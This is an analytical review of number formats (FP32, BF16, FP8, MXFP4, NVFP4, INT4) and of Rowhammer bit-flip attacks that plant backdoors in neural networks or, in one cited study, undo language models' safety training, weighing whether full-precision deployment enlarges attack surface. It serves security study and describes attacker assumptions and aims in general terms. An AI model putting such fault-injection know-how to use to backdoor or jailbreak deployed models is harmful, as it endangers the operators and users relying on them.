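# Full-Precision and Quantized Neural Networks in Deployment: Accuracy, Memory Faults and Attack Surface

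## The argument, and the number formats and memory faults behind it

A neural network is stored mostly as a long list of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each unit responds to each of its inputs. Training determines the weights, and the deployed model then applies them to new inputs, which is called inference. The weights are held in memory as bits, in one of several number formats. In most of the security literature, full precision means that every weight is a 32-bit floating-point number (FP32). Quantization rounds each weight to a much shorter code, often eight or four bits long, and keeps a shared multiplier that turns the codes back into approximate values. Quantized models take less memory and usually run faster, but they lose some accuracy.

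The choice bears on security because hardware faults, and some attackers, can flip single bits in memory. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, showed that one such flip can plant hidden behaviour in an FP32 image classifier. They motivated the work with a claim about practice: many deployments favour full-precision models for their accuracy, while earlier attacks of this kind went after quantized ones. The five earlier attacks that Li and colleagues list all target quantized models and need on the order of ten or a hundred flips each. (A one-flip attack on quantized models now exists too, in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*.) The worry behind the claim, written out as an argument, has three premises:

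1. Deployments that can afford floating point keep it, because quantization costs accuracy.
2. One flipped bit can change a floating-point weight far more than a quantized one.
3. Attackers can produce such flips in the memory of a deployed model.

The conclusion is that preferring floating point enlarges the attack surface, the set of places where an outsider can interfere with the system.

Li and colleagues support the premise about deployments with three citations but give no count of actual systems. They say quantized models run on phones, edge devices and other hardware with little memory, while full-precision models run where resources are abundant. The premise about the size of a flip is generally accepted. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) note in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that researchers widely regard quantization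 as protection against random bit flips, because a flip can't change a low-precision weight as much. Whether attackers can cause the flips they want depends on the memory chips.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow from them alone, because a big change to a weight may be useless to an attacker, and the attacker can flip other bits instead. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) uses "attack surface" to mean vulnerable bits in the compiled program that runs the network, and a program has such bits whatever the format of the weights. Quantized models also keep some parameters in wide formats, and Abumandour and colleagues attack those parameters.

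### Floating-point formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. It has a sign bit S, an exponent field E that sets the order of magnitude, and a mantissa field M that holds the digits. Darvish Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, an industry standard for low-bit formats, give the value as

v = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

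where m is the number of mantissa bits. The bias is a constant that lets an unsigned field express negative exponents. FP32 has eight exponent bits, a bias of 127 and 23 mantissa bits. The number 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its sign bit is 0, its exponent field holds 126 (01111110 in binary) and only the first mantissa bit is set. When the exponent field is all zeros, the leading 1 in the bracket drops out and the power becomes 2^(1 − bias). The format reaches zero and the very small "subnormal" numbers this way. An exponent field of all ones stands for infinity or for NaN, "not a number", the result of an undefined operation.

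Some bits of such a number affect its value far more than others. Mantissa bits adjust the value within a factor of two, whereas each exponent bit multiplies it by a power of two. In an example from Li and colleagues, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.75 gives about 2.5 × 10³⁸.

FP16 and BF16 are 16-bit alternatives to FP32. FP16, the older format, has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, which give it less range than FP32 but more precision than BF16. BF16, developed at Google Brain, is the upper half of an FP32 number, with the same eight exponent bits and bias but only seven mantissa bits. Processors from Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA all support BF16, according to *Golden Ruler*, a catalogue of numeric formats (Vasilev, 2026). Papers on language models often call BF16 and FP16 weights "full precision" too. "Unquantized 16-bit" is a safer name, because an attack shown on FP32 weights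 does not automatically carry over to 16-bit weights. FP16, unlike BF16, does not share FP32's exponent format.

### Integer codes and shared scales

Most quantized models in the attack literature store integers in an encoding called two's complement. The bits of an eight-bit integer have the values −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the integer is the sum of the values whose bits are 1. So 00111011 is 32 + 16 + 8 + 2 + 1 = 59, and 10111011, which has the same lower seven bits, is 59 − 128 = −69. The range is −128 to 127 for eight bits and −8 to 7 for four. Designers often leave the most negative code unused to keep the range symmetric. For instance, *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) defines INT4 as the integers from −7 to 7.

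An integer between −127 and 127 is no use as a weight until something brings it to the right size. That is the job of the scale:

value = scale × code

Suppose the largest weight in a group has magnitude 0.635. An eight-bit quantizer can set the scale to 0.635 / 127 = 0.005. A weight of 0.293 in that group becomes 0.293 / 0.005 = 58.6, which rounds to the code 59. The hardware later multiplies the code by the scale to get 0.295. Some schemes subtract a constant, the zero point, from the code before multiplying. Symmetric schemes, like the one in this example, set the zero point to zero.

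One scale may serve a whole tensor (an array such as all the weights of a layer), a single channel of it, or a short block of consecutive weights. With smaller groups, each scale fits its weights more closely, but the model needs more scales. Most quantized models also keep some tensors in a wide format, and these are called high-precision tensors. They usually include biases, which are the constants that a layer adds to its sums, and the weights of normalization layers. These make up a tiny share of the parameters, and rounding them would hurt accuracy or numerical stability.

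The code can also be a small floating-point number with its own sign, exponent and mantissa, and the same rule applies. In a format named ExMy, x is the number of exponent bits and y is the number of mantissa bits. These formats also have a sign bit, except for E8M0, which has only eight exponent bits.

| Format | Bits per code | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Weights per scale | Type of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
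| FP32 | 32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | – | none |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | – | none |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | – | none |
| FP8 E4M3 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 | usually a tensor or channel | wider floating-point number |
| FP8 E5M2 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 | usually a tensor or channel | wider floating-point number |
| INT8 | 8 | in top bit | – | – | tensor, channel or block | usually floating point |
| INT4 | 4 | in top bit | – | – | usually a channel or block | usually floating point |
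| MXFP4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 32 | E8M0 (a power of two) |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 16 | E4M3, plus one FP32 scale per tensor |

The two FP8 encodings come from *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), a joint proposal by engineers at NVIDIA, Arm and Intel. It recommends E4M3 for weights and activations (a network's intermediate results) and E5M2 for the gradients that training computes. E5M2 treats infinity and NaN as the larger formats do, and its largest value is 57,344. E4M3 has no infinities and uses only one mantissa pattern for NaN, which frees bit patterns that raise its largest value from 240 to 448. Both ranges are narrow for a network, so software picks a scale that brings the largest magnitude in a tensor close to the format's maximum.

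MXFP4 and NVFP4 both use four-bit E2M1 codes with a bias of 1. For the four possible exponents, the formula gives 0 and 0.5, 1 and 1.5, 2 and 3, and 4 and 6, each with either sign. A code can therefore represent only fifteen distinct values, and none of the sixteen bit patterns means infinity or NaN. Representing any other value requires the scale.

In MXFP4, each block of 32 weights shares a scale, which is a power of two stored in eight bits. Under the standard's rule, the scale is the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's largest magnitude, divided by 4, the largest power of two a code can represent. For a block whose largest weight is 0.635, the scale is 0.5 / 4 = 0.125. A weight of 0.293 in that block, divided by the scale, is 2.34, which rounds to the code 2 and decodes to 0.25. If the scale's eight bits are all ones, the scale is NaN and every weight in the block reads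 as NaN, whatever its code.

NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, halves the block size and replaces the power-of-two scale with an E4M3 number, which has fraction bits as well as an exponent. The scale can then map the largest weight of each block almost exactly onto 6. In the same example, the scale would be about 0.106, and 0.293 would be decoded as roughly 0.32. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) points out that at least one weight in each block of 16 therefore gets nearly FP8 precision. An E4M3 scale covers far fewer orders of magnitude than a power of two with an eight-bit exponent, so NVFP4 also needs an FP32 scale for the whole tensor.

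Block scales add to the storage. *MXCode* (2026) calculates the bits per weight as the width of the code plus the width of the scale divided by the block size. This gives 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits for MXFP4 and 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits for NVFP4, excluding the single scale per tensor. MXFP4 is 3.8 times smaller than BF16, as *CertiSum* (2026) notes, and current accelerators such as NVIDIA's Blackwell and AMD's MI350X multiply MXFP4 matrices natively. MXFP4 is part of the open industry standard, but no open standard covered NVFP4 when Vasilev compiled his catalogue in June 2026.

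### How bits flip in memory

A computer's main memory is almost always dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). Each DRAM cell holds one bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. Cells lie in rows, and the chip activates a whole row to read or write any part of it. Because the charge leaks, the memory has to refresh every row many times a second. A deployed model typically keeps its weights in DRAM and reads the same copy for each input, so a flipped bit affects every later answer until something overwrites the weight or the operator reloads the model from disk. The operating system allocates memory in pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes. A page of that size holds 1,024 FP32 weights or 8,192 four-bit codes.

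Rowhammer is an attack in which a program activates one row of memory over and over, making cells in nearby rows leak charge faster. If it does so often enough between two refreshes, some of those cells flip. The program needs no permission to access the nearby rows, so Rowhammer can cross the barrier between one user's memory and another's. Researchers have demonstrated it on phones and servers, from JavaScript in a browser and over a network. Manufacturers responded with Target Row Refresh, which works inside the chip to give extra refreshes to rows at risk, but attackers have found access patterns that get past it. The limits on the attacker are mostly physical. Only a sparse set of cells can flip, and their positions, and whether each goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, depend on the individual chip. To flip a particular bit of a weight, an attacker must run code on the same machine and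 get that bit stored in a cell that flips in the right direction.

Error-correcting code, or ECC, is the oldest defence against flipped bits of any origin. The memory stores extra check bits alongside the data, each recording whether a subset of the data bits contains an even or odd number of ones. On every read, the memory controller recomputes the check bits, and the pattern of mismatches identifies the flipped bit. A common arrangement adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits, enough to repair any single flip and detect any two. Three or more flips in the same 64 bits can go undetected. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ECC makes Rowhammer harder but say that most consumer-grade systems lack it. They ran their attack on two machines with Intel desktop processors. Their argument has a gap because its premise about deployments concerns well-resourced environments, which are often servers,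 where ECC is common.

### Random and chosen flips

A random flip hits a bit that nobody picked. A failing cell, a particle strike, or an attacker who can hammer memory but cannot aim can cause one. A chosen flip hits a bit that an attacker selected for its effect. The distinction matters for the second premise because the usual claim that quantization protects a model concerns random flips. The protection is much less certain against chosen flips, because *DeepHammer* (2020) used Rowhammer to flip selected bits of quantized networks and reduced their accuracy.

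Most of these attacks assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and exact weights. The attacker needs the weights to calculate which bit flip would have the largest effect. *Deep TROJ* (2024) also assumes the attacker knows where the weights are stored in memory. Li and colleagues assume the attacker also has a small set of ordinary inputs, but no access to the training data or the training process. Knowing the weights is a mild assumption for a model that anyone can download, but a strong one for a private model behind a company's interface. Abumandour and colleagues designed their attack to work without knowing the weights.

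On real hardware, hammering a memory row to flip one chosen bit tends to flip others nearby. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), earlier attacks that plant hidden behaviour did not account for the full set of flips a given chip produces. An unplanned flip in an FP32 exponent can ruin the model that the attacker meant to leave working. The paper warns of the same danger for the most significant bits of INT8 weights.

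Attackers also differ in what they want from a flip. Some want to destroy accuracy, ideally until the model does no better than guessing, and the success rate of such an attack is the share of attempts that reduce the model to that level. Others want a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally on ordinary inputs but give the attacker's output whenever the input contains a certain trigger. For example, a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might read every sign correctly unless the sign carries a particular small pattern, in which case it reports a stop sign. For backdoors, the attack success rate is the share of trigger-bearing inputs that produce the attacker's output. Researchers report it alongside the accuracy on clean inputs, which should hardly change. Other attacks make a model get one specific input wrong and need no trigger.

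These aims require weight changes of different sizes. An attacker who wants to wreck a model benefits from the largest change available, which comes from flipping the top exponent bit. A backdoor needs a change large enough to redirect the model's output on inputs with the trigger but small enough to leave its other outputs alone. Li and colleagues therefore avoided the top exponent bit, because flipping it makes the model malfunction entirely. The premise that floating-point weights can change more than quantized ones directly supports the fear of sabotage, but it supports the fear of backdoors only where a format also allows flips that cause medium-sized changes.

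## Which formats deployed models actually use

For their claim about deployments, Li and colleagues cite three engineering papers published between 2018 and 2021, before large language models became a mass product. None is a survey of deployed systems. Li and colleagues also concede that quantized and full-precision models are both widely used.

### The papers behind the claim

In *HAQ*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018) built a program that chooses how many bits to give each layer of a network. After the program picks the bit widths, a simulator returns the time or energy the network would use on a given chip, and the program learns from the network's accuracy. They tested it on two versions of MobileNet, a compact image classifier designed for phones, and on the larger classifier ResNet-50. They report full-precision results only as a baseline.

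In *HAQ*, Wang and colleagues successfully quantized networks for both a cloud accelerator and an edge device, so the paper is an odd citation for a preference for full precision. On the cloud chip, a MobileNet with mixed bit widths took about 100 milliseconds, compared with 151 using eight bits throughout, and was slightly more accurate. ResNet-50 with weights averaging about four bits came within 0.01 percentage points of the 32-bit original's accuracy. If these results bear on practice at all, they are a reason to quantize in data centres too.

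*DNNTune* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that analyses how each layer of a network behaves on several platforms, to help a developer choose whether to run the network in the cloud, on the phone or split between the two. The paper describes networks moving from the cloud to phones as phone makers add AI chips. According to Li and colleagues, quantized models are the norm on these devices.

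The third citation comes closest to supporting the claim. In *Auto-Split*, Banitalebi-Dehkordi, Vedula and colleagues (2021) describe a prototype from Huawei Cloud that cuts a network in two, runs the first part on a device such as a camera and sends the intermediate results to a server for the rest. The software looks for the cut and the on-device bit widths that give the shortest total delay within limits on memory and error. They assume that the cloud part keeps its original bit widths, since the cloud has no resource limits compared with the device. This simplifies the mathematics because the time for each cloud layer becomes a constant and quantization error has to be added up only over the layers on the device.

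Nobody tested that assumption, although it is still weak evidence about practice because engineers at a cloud provider found it natural to make in 2021. The assumption also has some basis in the paper, where object detectors lost 10% to 50% of their detection score when all layers were converted to eight bits. But in the one case study from customer sites, a licence-plate reader for car parks, the eight-bit model scored 88.4% and the floating-point model 88.2%.

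Li and colleagues attack full-precision models, which they define as 32-bit floating point. Even their best source, *Auto-Split*, describes a different format. Its "original" bit width is 16, and the cloud baseline in its experiments is FP16.

### The case that quantized models prevail

Two years before Li and colleagues, Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, argued that users are willing, or even forced, to adopt quantized models. They give three reasons:

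- Rounding a released model after training may spoil it, so people who need a quantized model take one that the developer or a specialist service has already prepared.
- Customers of a cloud service get whatever format the provider has picked.
- People who run large open models usually download quantized checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), because these are smaller and faster. The example is GPT4All, a family of chat models for ordinary computers.

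Of these reasons, the one about large open models has held up best over time. The difficulty of rounding a model well could just as easily persuade a cautious user to keep the original. Customers have no say in the format, but we cannot infer from that which one the provider uses.

In July 2025, Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues described a general trend towards quantization in deployment, in formats such as FP8 and INT8. Their paper, *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, studies bit flips that undo language models' safety training. Their unquantized baseline is FP16, and they did not test a language model in FP32.

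These descriptions of practice all come from attack papers, and each makes the format it attacks look common. Li and colleagues, who flip bits in FP32 weights, report a preference for FP32, while Dong and colleagues, who attack quantized models, report that users adopt quantized models. None of these papers counts deployments, so better evidence has to come from the people who build and serve models.

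### What developers of open-weight models release

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so the release format is public. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 at the end of 2024. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in MXFP4 in August 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in INT4 that November. In each of these models, most of the weights are in the low-precision format, but some tensors are kept at higher precision.

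DeepSeek's next generation of models goes further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report, covers two mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router sends each piece of text to a few of them. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for any one piece of text. Memory has to hold all the experts even though most are idle at any moment, so storing them in fewer bits is the obvious way to save space. The 1.6 trillion weights would take 6.4 terabytes in FP32, 3.2 in BF16 and 0.85 in MXFP4, which uses 4.25 bits per weight.

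DeepSeek stores the routed experts (the ones the router chooses among) in FP4 and most of the rest in FP8. According to the documentation of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, attention layers and other linear layers always use FP8 with a scale per block. The documentation lists MXFP4 for the experts of V4-Flash, the smaller model, and FP8 for those of V4-Flash-Base. A base model has finished general training on text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek's model card, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, lists "FP8 Mixed" for the base models of both sizes and "FP4 + FP8 Mixed" for the finished ones.

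People use the lower-precision version of DeepSeek's V4. This is possible because DeepSeek applies quantization-aware training in the last phase of training. The model computes with rounded weights while the training software makes small corrections to a separate FP32 copy, so the network adapts to the rounding before deployment. The finished model is publicly available only in quantized form, and its model card lists no floating-point original that an operator with enough memory could choose for greater accuracy.

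An FP32 copy exists inside DeepSeek during training. Li and colleagues mention that a bit flip in the final stage of training could leave a permanent backdoor in the saved model. But the attacker would need access to a machine in the developer's training cluster, and the paper's threat model concerns the machine that serves the model.

### Hardware and the scarcity of memory

Low-precision hardware predates this generation of models. Wang and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Turing processors could handle four-bit and eight-bit arithmetic in 2018. NVIDIA's later Hopper chips are widely used for FP8, but *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that they lack native support for MXFP4 and NVFP4. Blackwell and AMD's MI350X have native FP4 arithmetic, as noted above.

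Operators can store weights in four bits even without hardware support for the format, because a processor can read the short codes from memory and widen them just before it multiplies. DeepSeek gets no extra arithmetic speed from FP4 yet, even on chips that support it, because the peak rate for multiplying FP4 by FP8 is the same as for FP8 by FP8. Its engineers estimate that future hardware could make the mixed operation a third more efficient. For now, the benefit is that FP4 weights take up less memory and less time to read.

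Computing resources can be scarce even in a data centre. Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. A large provider has far more memory than a phone, but also a far larger model and a queue of customers. If the weights take half the space, the same machines can serve more customers. Large providers therefore also face the pressure to quantize that Li and colleagues associate with small devices.

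Quantization has also spread beyond the weights. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed so far in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a September update, describes a main KV cache in FP4.

### From release format to serving format

Users can convert a model after downloading it, so its release format doesn't show which format they run. Most of the conversions on record keep the precision about as low or reduce it further. NVIDIA (2026) published an NVFP4 version of V4-Pro in August. A community model card, *DeepSeek V4 Flash W4A16 FP8*, describes a version of V4-Flash that stores the experts as four-bit integers so that it can run on both Hopper's H200 and Blackwell workstations. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used public four-bit versions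 of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 because larger versions would not fit in the available GPU memory.

The most extreme case is *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026), a system that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. It converts the FP4 experts to between two and four bits, depending on the layer, and keeps other layers in an eight-bit floating-point format.

Some conversions store weights in a wider format than the original release. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4*, a documentation page for its model-training software, lists a verified export of V4-Flash in BF16, dated August 2026. Widening a four-bit weight to BF16 does not restore the precision lost to rounding, so the copy is no more accurate than the release. It is a different target for a bit-flip attacker, however, because every weight again has eight exponent bits in memory. A developer who loads such a copy for convenience takes on whatever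 exposure the wide format brings.

The formats of closed models are harder to determine because outsiders cannot inspect the model files and depend on what the company discloses about its servers. Dong and colleagues' remark that the provider decides the format applies fully here, and a provider could change it without its customers noticing. Closed laboratories also have the economic reasons to quantize described above, and OpenAI's choice of MXFP4 for gpt-oss shows that one of them can do it. Neither fact establishes which format OpenAI uses to serve its main models.

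This gap matters less to the security argument than it might seem, because even if a closed model runs in a wide format, a white-box attacker would first have to steal its weights. Li and colleagues rate the practical risk as low, partly because many companies keep their models confidential. Attackers can get the weights of the leading open models described here without stealing them, but those models are quantized. Large language models therefore rarely combine the accessible weights and wide format that the attack needs, at least when that format is FP32.

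### Small classifiers, edge devices and regulated uses

The premise is more plausible for small models. Li and colleagues tested their attack on image classifiers, which common training software saves in FP32 by default. ResNet-50 takes 97 megabytes in FP32 and 12 at four bits, according to Wang and colleagues. That difference would hardly matter on a server with hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Many small classifiers probably run in FP32 for that reason, and not necessarily for accuracy.

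Quantizing for security would be a sacrifice for operators who need FP32's accuracy, but it may take only some engineering time for those who use FP32 because it is the default. An operator who classifies millions of images a day has a reason to quantize anyway, since smaller formats also save time and energy.

There is no real disagreement that edge devices use quantized models. The camera in the licence-plate system could not hold the 295-megabyte floating-point model, but the eight-bit version took only 44 megabytes. That version took 2.8 seconds per result when it ran entirely on the camera. The split system, which ran only the first part on the camera in eight bits, took 0.63 seconds.

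FP32 might well remain in use in regulated and scientific applications. A supplier that has validated a medical classifier in FP32 would have to validate the quantized version again, to save perhaps a hundred megabytes. A physicist who feeds a network's output into further calculations may care about numerical errors too small to change a label. These are reasons to expect FP32, not evidence of its use. Li and colleagues name medical imaging and autonomous driving as fields where an attack could endanger the public, but they cite nothing about the formats used there. The expectation may be wrong for driving, which Wang and colleagues list among the applications whose tight limits on delay and energy led researchers to quantize.

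### Three meanings of "full precision"

Part of the dispute is over what "full precision" means. The table classifies some of the models above under three possible definitions, based on the format of most of their weights.

| Model | Stored weights | FP32 | Unquantized, 16 or 32 bits | Any floating-point format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers attacked by Li and colleagues | FP32 | yes | yes | yes |
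| Cloud part of a network in Banitalebi-Dehkordi and colleagues | FP16 | no | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | mostly FP8 | no | no | yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro | FP4 experts, mostly FP8 elsewhere | no | no | yes |
| Four-bit Kimi K2 in *Reading Between the Dots* | INT4 experts, FP16 elsewhere | no | no | no |

Li and colleagues divide models into full-precision ones, with 32-bit floating-point weights, and quantized ones, whose weights are typically two's complement integers. BF16, FP8 and FP4 fit neither description, and most of the weights in DeepSeek-V4 are in FP8 or FP4. Banitalebi-Dehkordi and colleagues use "full precision" for models that run in FP16, so the term has different meanings in the two papers, even though one cites the other.

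Zahran and colleagues are stricter and call only FP32 full precision. But they too make a mistake when they write that quantization formats lack the exponent bits that make FP32 easy to attack. FP8, one of the formats they test, has four or five exponent bits.

The number format that papers call "original" has changed over time. For Wang and colleagues in 2018, the original ResNet-50 had 32-bit weights. *Auto-Split*, three years later, uses 16 bits for the original model. *DeepInfer-Mac* measures the damage from its compression against "the original FP4 experts", so its baseline for accuracy is a four-bit format.

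If full precision means FP32, the premise that deployed models use it is false for the leading open-weight language models and for most edge devices, and plausible but undocumented for small classifiers on servers. If full precision includes unquantized 16-bit weights, the premise also holds for the cloud models that Huawei's engineers had in mind and for the BF16 copies that developers make for their own tools, but still not for the official releases of DeepSeek-V4.

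The premise holds for those releases only if "full precision" means any floating-point format, and that definition weakens the argument. Operators who run V4 in FP4 and FP8 have not avoided quantization for the sake of accuracy, and a single bit flip cannot push one of their weights from 0.75 to 10³⁸. Widening the definition to cover more deployments therefore means the argument can rely less on what a flipped bit does to an FP32 weight.

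## What accuracy quantization costs, and why

The first premise of the security argument is that operators keep floating point because quantization reduces accuracy. The loss ranges from unmeasurable to total, depending on the number of bits, the rounding method, the model and the task. Recent tests mostly compare quantized language models with their unquantized 16-bit (BF16) originals, so they provide much less evidence about the loss relative to FP32.

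### How the largest value sets the error

A quantizer makes two kinds of error. Rounding error occurs when a value falls between two codes and the quantizer moves it to the nearer one. Clipping error occurs when a value lies beyond the largest code and the quantizer reduces it to that code. A larger scale reduces clipping but spreads the codes further apart, which increases rounding error. The simplest rule avoids clipping by matching the largest magnitude in the group to the largest code, but that one value then determines how coarsely the quantizer rounds all the others.

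When the weights 0.02, −0.11, 0.31 and 0.75 are quantized together to INT4 codes from −7 to 7, the scale is 0.75/7, or about 0.107. The smallest weight, 0.02, rounds to zero, but the other three stay close to their original values. Adding an outlier of 8.0 to the group raises the scale to 8/7, or about 1.14, and 0.02, −0.11 and 0.31 all round to zero. INT8 has 127 positive codes instead of seven, so even with the outlier it approximately preserves three of the original four weights.

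| Original weight | INT4, no outlier | INT4, with outlier | INT8, with outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.11 | −0.107 | 0 | −0.126 |
| 0.31 | 0.321 | 0 | 0.315 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.143 | 0.756 |
| 8.0 | – | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The quantizer could instead keep the scale of 0.107 and clip the outlier. The four small weights would then round to the same values as before, but 8.0 would become 0.75.

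*Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* calls the range of values that round to zero the dead zone. In INT4 it covers magnitudes below 1/14 of the group's largest, and in INT8 those below 1/254. The four-bit floating-point codes of MXFP4 and NVFP4 are closer together near zero than INT4's, so their dead zone ends at about 1/24. But they are farther apart at the top of the range, with no code between 4 and 6.

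BF16 does not have this problem because each weight has its own exponent, which limits the rounding error to about 0.4% of that weight, regardless of the neighbouring weights. INT8's maximum error is also about 0.4%, but of the largest weight in the group. The separate exponents give floating point its accuracy advantage, but a flipped bit does the most damage when it is in the exponent.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, put the effect of outliers into a formula. They measure the ratio of signal to quantization noise in decibels, and for b-bit integers with normally distributed values they derive

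ratio ≈ 4.78 + 6.02b − 20 log₁₀ κ − 20 log₁₀ ρ

Here κ, the crest factor, is the largest magnitude in the group divided by the group's root-mean-square value. The last term is the penalty for restricting scales to powers of two, with ρ between 1 and 2. Each extra bit adds about 6 decibels, which halves the typical error. Doubling the crest factor subtracts the same 6 decibels, so an outlier that doubles it cancels the benefit of one bit in every code in the group.

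Power-of-two scales can also cause clipping. Under the standard rule for MXFP4, the largest value in a block ends up between 4 and 8 after scaling, but the largest value the format can represent is 6. A block whose largest weight is 0.95 gets a scale of 0.125, so the scaled weight is 7.6. The quantizer clips it to 6, which decodes as 0.75, a loss of about a fifth. In *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, an AMD study, Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) propose doubling the scale whenever the scaled maximum reaches 7. The 0.95 then decodes as 1.0. Their rule beat the standard one in 67% of the configurations they tried, though only by 0.12 percentage points on average.

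### Ways to reduce the error

Smaller blocks limit how many weights lose precision because of an outlier. If the 8.0 falls in a different block, the other four weights keep their scale of 0.107. Chen and colleagues measured crest factors in the weights, activations and gradients of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. With one scale per channel, a quarter of the tensors had a crest factor above 12. The threshold for the top quarter fell to 3 with blocks of 32 values and to 2.4 with blocks of 16. By the formula, reducing the crest factor from 12 to 3 is equivalent to adding two bits per value.

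Block size also affects whether integers or small floats are more accurate. With power-of-two scales, eight-bit integers are more accurate than eight-bit floats up to a crest factor of about 7.5, but four-bit integers are more accurate than four-bit floats only below about 2. In blocks of 32, integers are therefore usually better at eight bits and floats at four.

The quantizer can also store outliers in a wider format, as the 2022 method LLM.int8() does with whole channels, or spread them out with a Hadamard rotation, which replaces the values in a block with scaled sums and differences of all of them. A block containing 8, 0, 0 and 0 becomes 4, 4, 4 and 4, which has the same sum of squares but half the maximum. Rotating the activations to match leaves the product of weights and activations unchanged.

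Rotation doesn't improve accuracy in every format. Across six Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters, Frumkin and colleagues found that rotating blocks of 32 raised MXFP4 accuracy by 1.17 points on average but lowered NVFP4 accuracy by 0.45. *Bridging the Gap* offers an explanation for the NVFP4 loss. NVFP4's blocks are so small that an outlier affects few other values, and its finer scale preserves the largest value almost exactly. Rotation spreads the rounding error evenly over the block, so the largest value is preserved less accurately.

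Post-training calibration uses sample inputs to choose better codes or scales. The baseline, round-to-nearest, rounds each weight independently. GPTQ, a widely used alternative, rounds a weight matrix one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each step so that the layer's output on the sample inputs changes as little as possible. Frumkin and colleagues measured an average gain over round-to-nearest of 1.32 points for MXFP4 and 0.78 for NVFP4.

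A better quantization method can improve accuracy more than a change of number format. *Bridging the Gap* reported a relative accuracy loss of around 10% for models in MXFP4. According to *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026), better scaling alone reduces the average gap between MXFP4 and NVFP4 from 10% to less than 1%. When Frumkin and colleagues searched for the best method for each model, MXFP4 did better on two models and NVFP4 on four.

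The remedy that takes the most computation is further training. One form is quantization-aware training, which DeepSeek used for V4. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can make a finished model less accurate. The NVIDIA researchers used a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning (trial and reward). On AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition, the BF16 model scored 63.5% and a calibrated NVFP4 copy scored 58.7%. Quantization-aware training on example solutions from an earlier training stage lowered the score to 46.1%, because the model lost part of what it had learned through reinforcement learning.

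Their alternative, quantization-aware distillation, trains the quantized copy to reproduce the original's probabilities for each next word. It brought the score back to 62.0%. In a test on another model, copies trained either way predicted held-out text about as well as the original. But the distilled copy's probabilities were almost the same as the original's (a divergence of 0.004), while those from ordinary quantization-aware training were noticeably different (0.311). NVIDIA has since used distillation for a released model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the NVFP4 version keeps a median of 99.5% of the BF16-weight model's score over 35 benchmarks.

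### Losses by bit width and model size

In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the three sizes of Llama 3.1. They tested FP8 and INT8 for both weights and activations, and INT4 for weights with activations left at 16 bits. The table gives the share of the BF16 score that each version kept on the harder of their two academic test suites.

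| Format | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 101.2% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| INT8 | 101.5% | 97.3% | 98.3% |
| INT4, weights only | 96.1% | 97.4% | 98.9% |

FP8 caused essentially no loss of accuracy, and INT4 caused the smallest loss in the largest model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, covers smaller models. The developers converted five models to GGUF, a file format for personal computers, at several bit widths and averaged their scores on seven tests of mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge and instruction-following.

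| Parameters | BF16 | Eight-bit | Four-bit | Four-bit minus BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 billion (4 billion active) | 85.3 | 85.6 | 85.6 | +0.3 |
| 32 billion | 84.7 | 85.5 | 85.4 | +0.7 |
| 7 billion | 79.4 | 79.7 | 77.3 | −2.1 |
| 3.7 billion | 73.2 | 71.4 | 66.3 | −6.9 |
| 0.9 billion | 58.8 | 57.9 | 53.5 | −5.3 |

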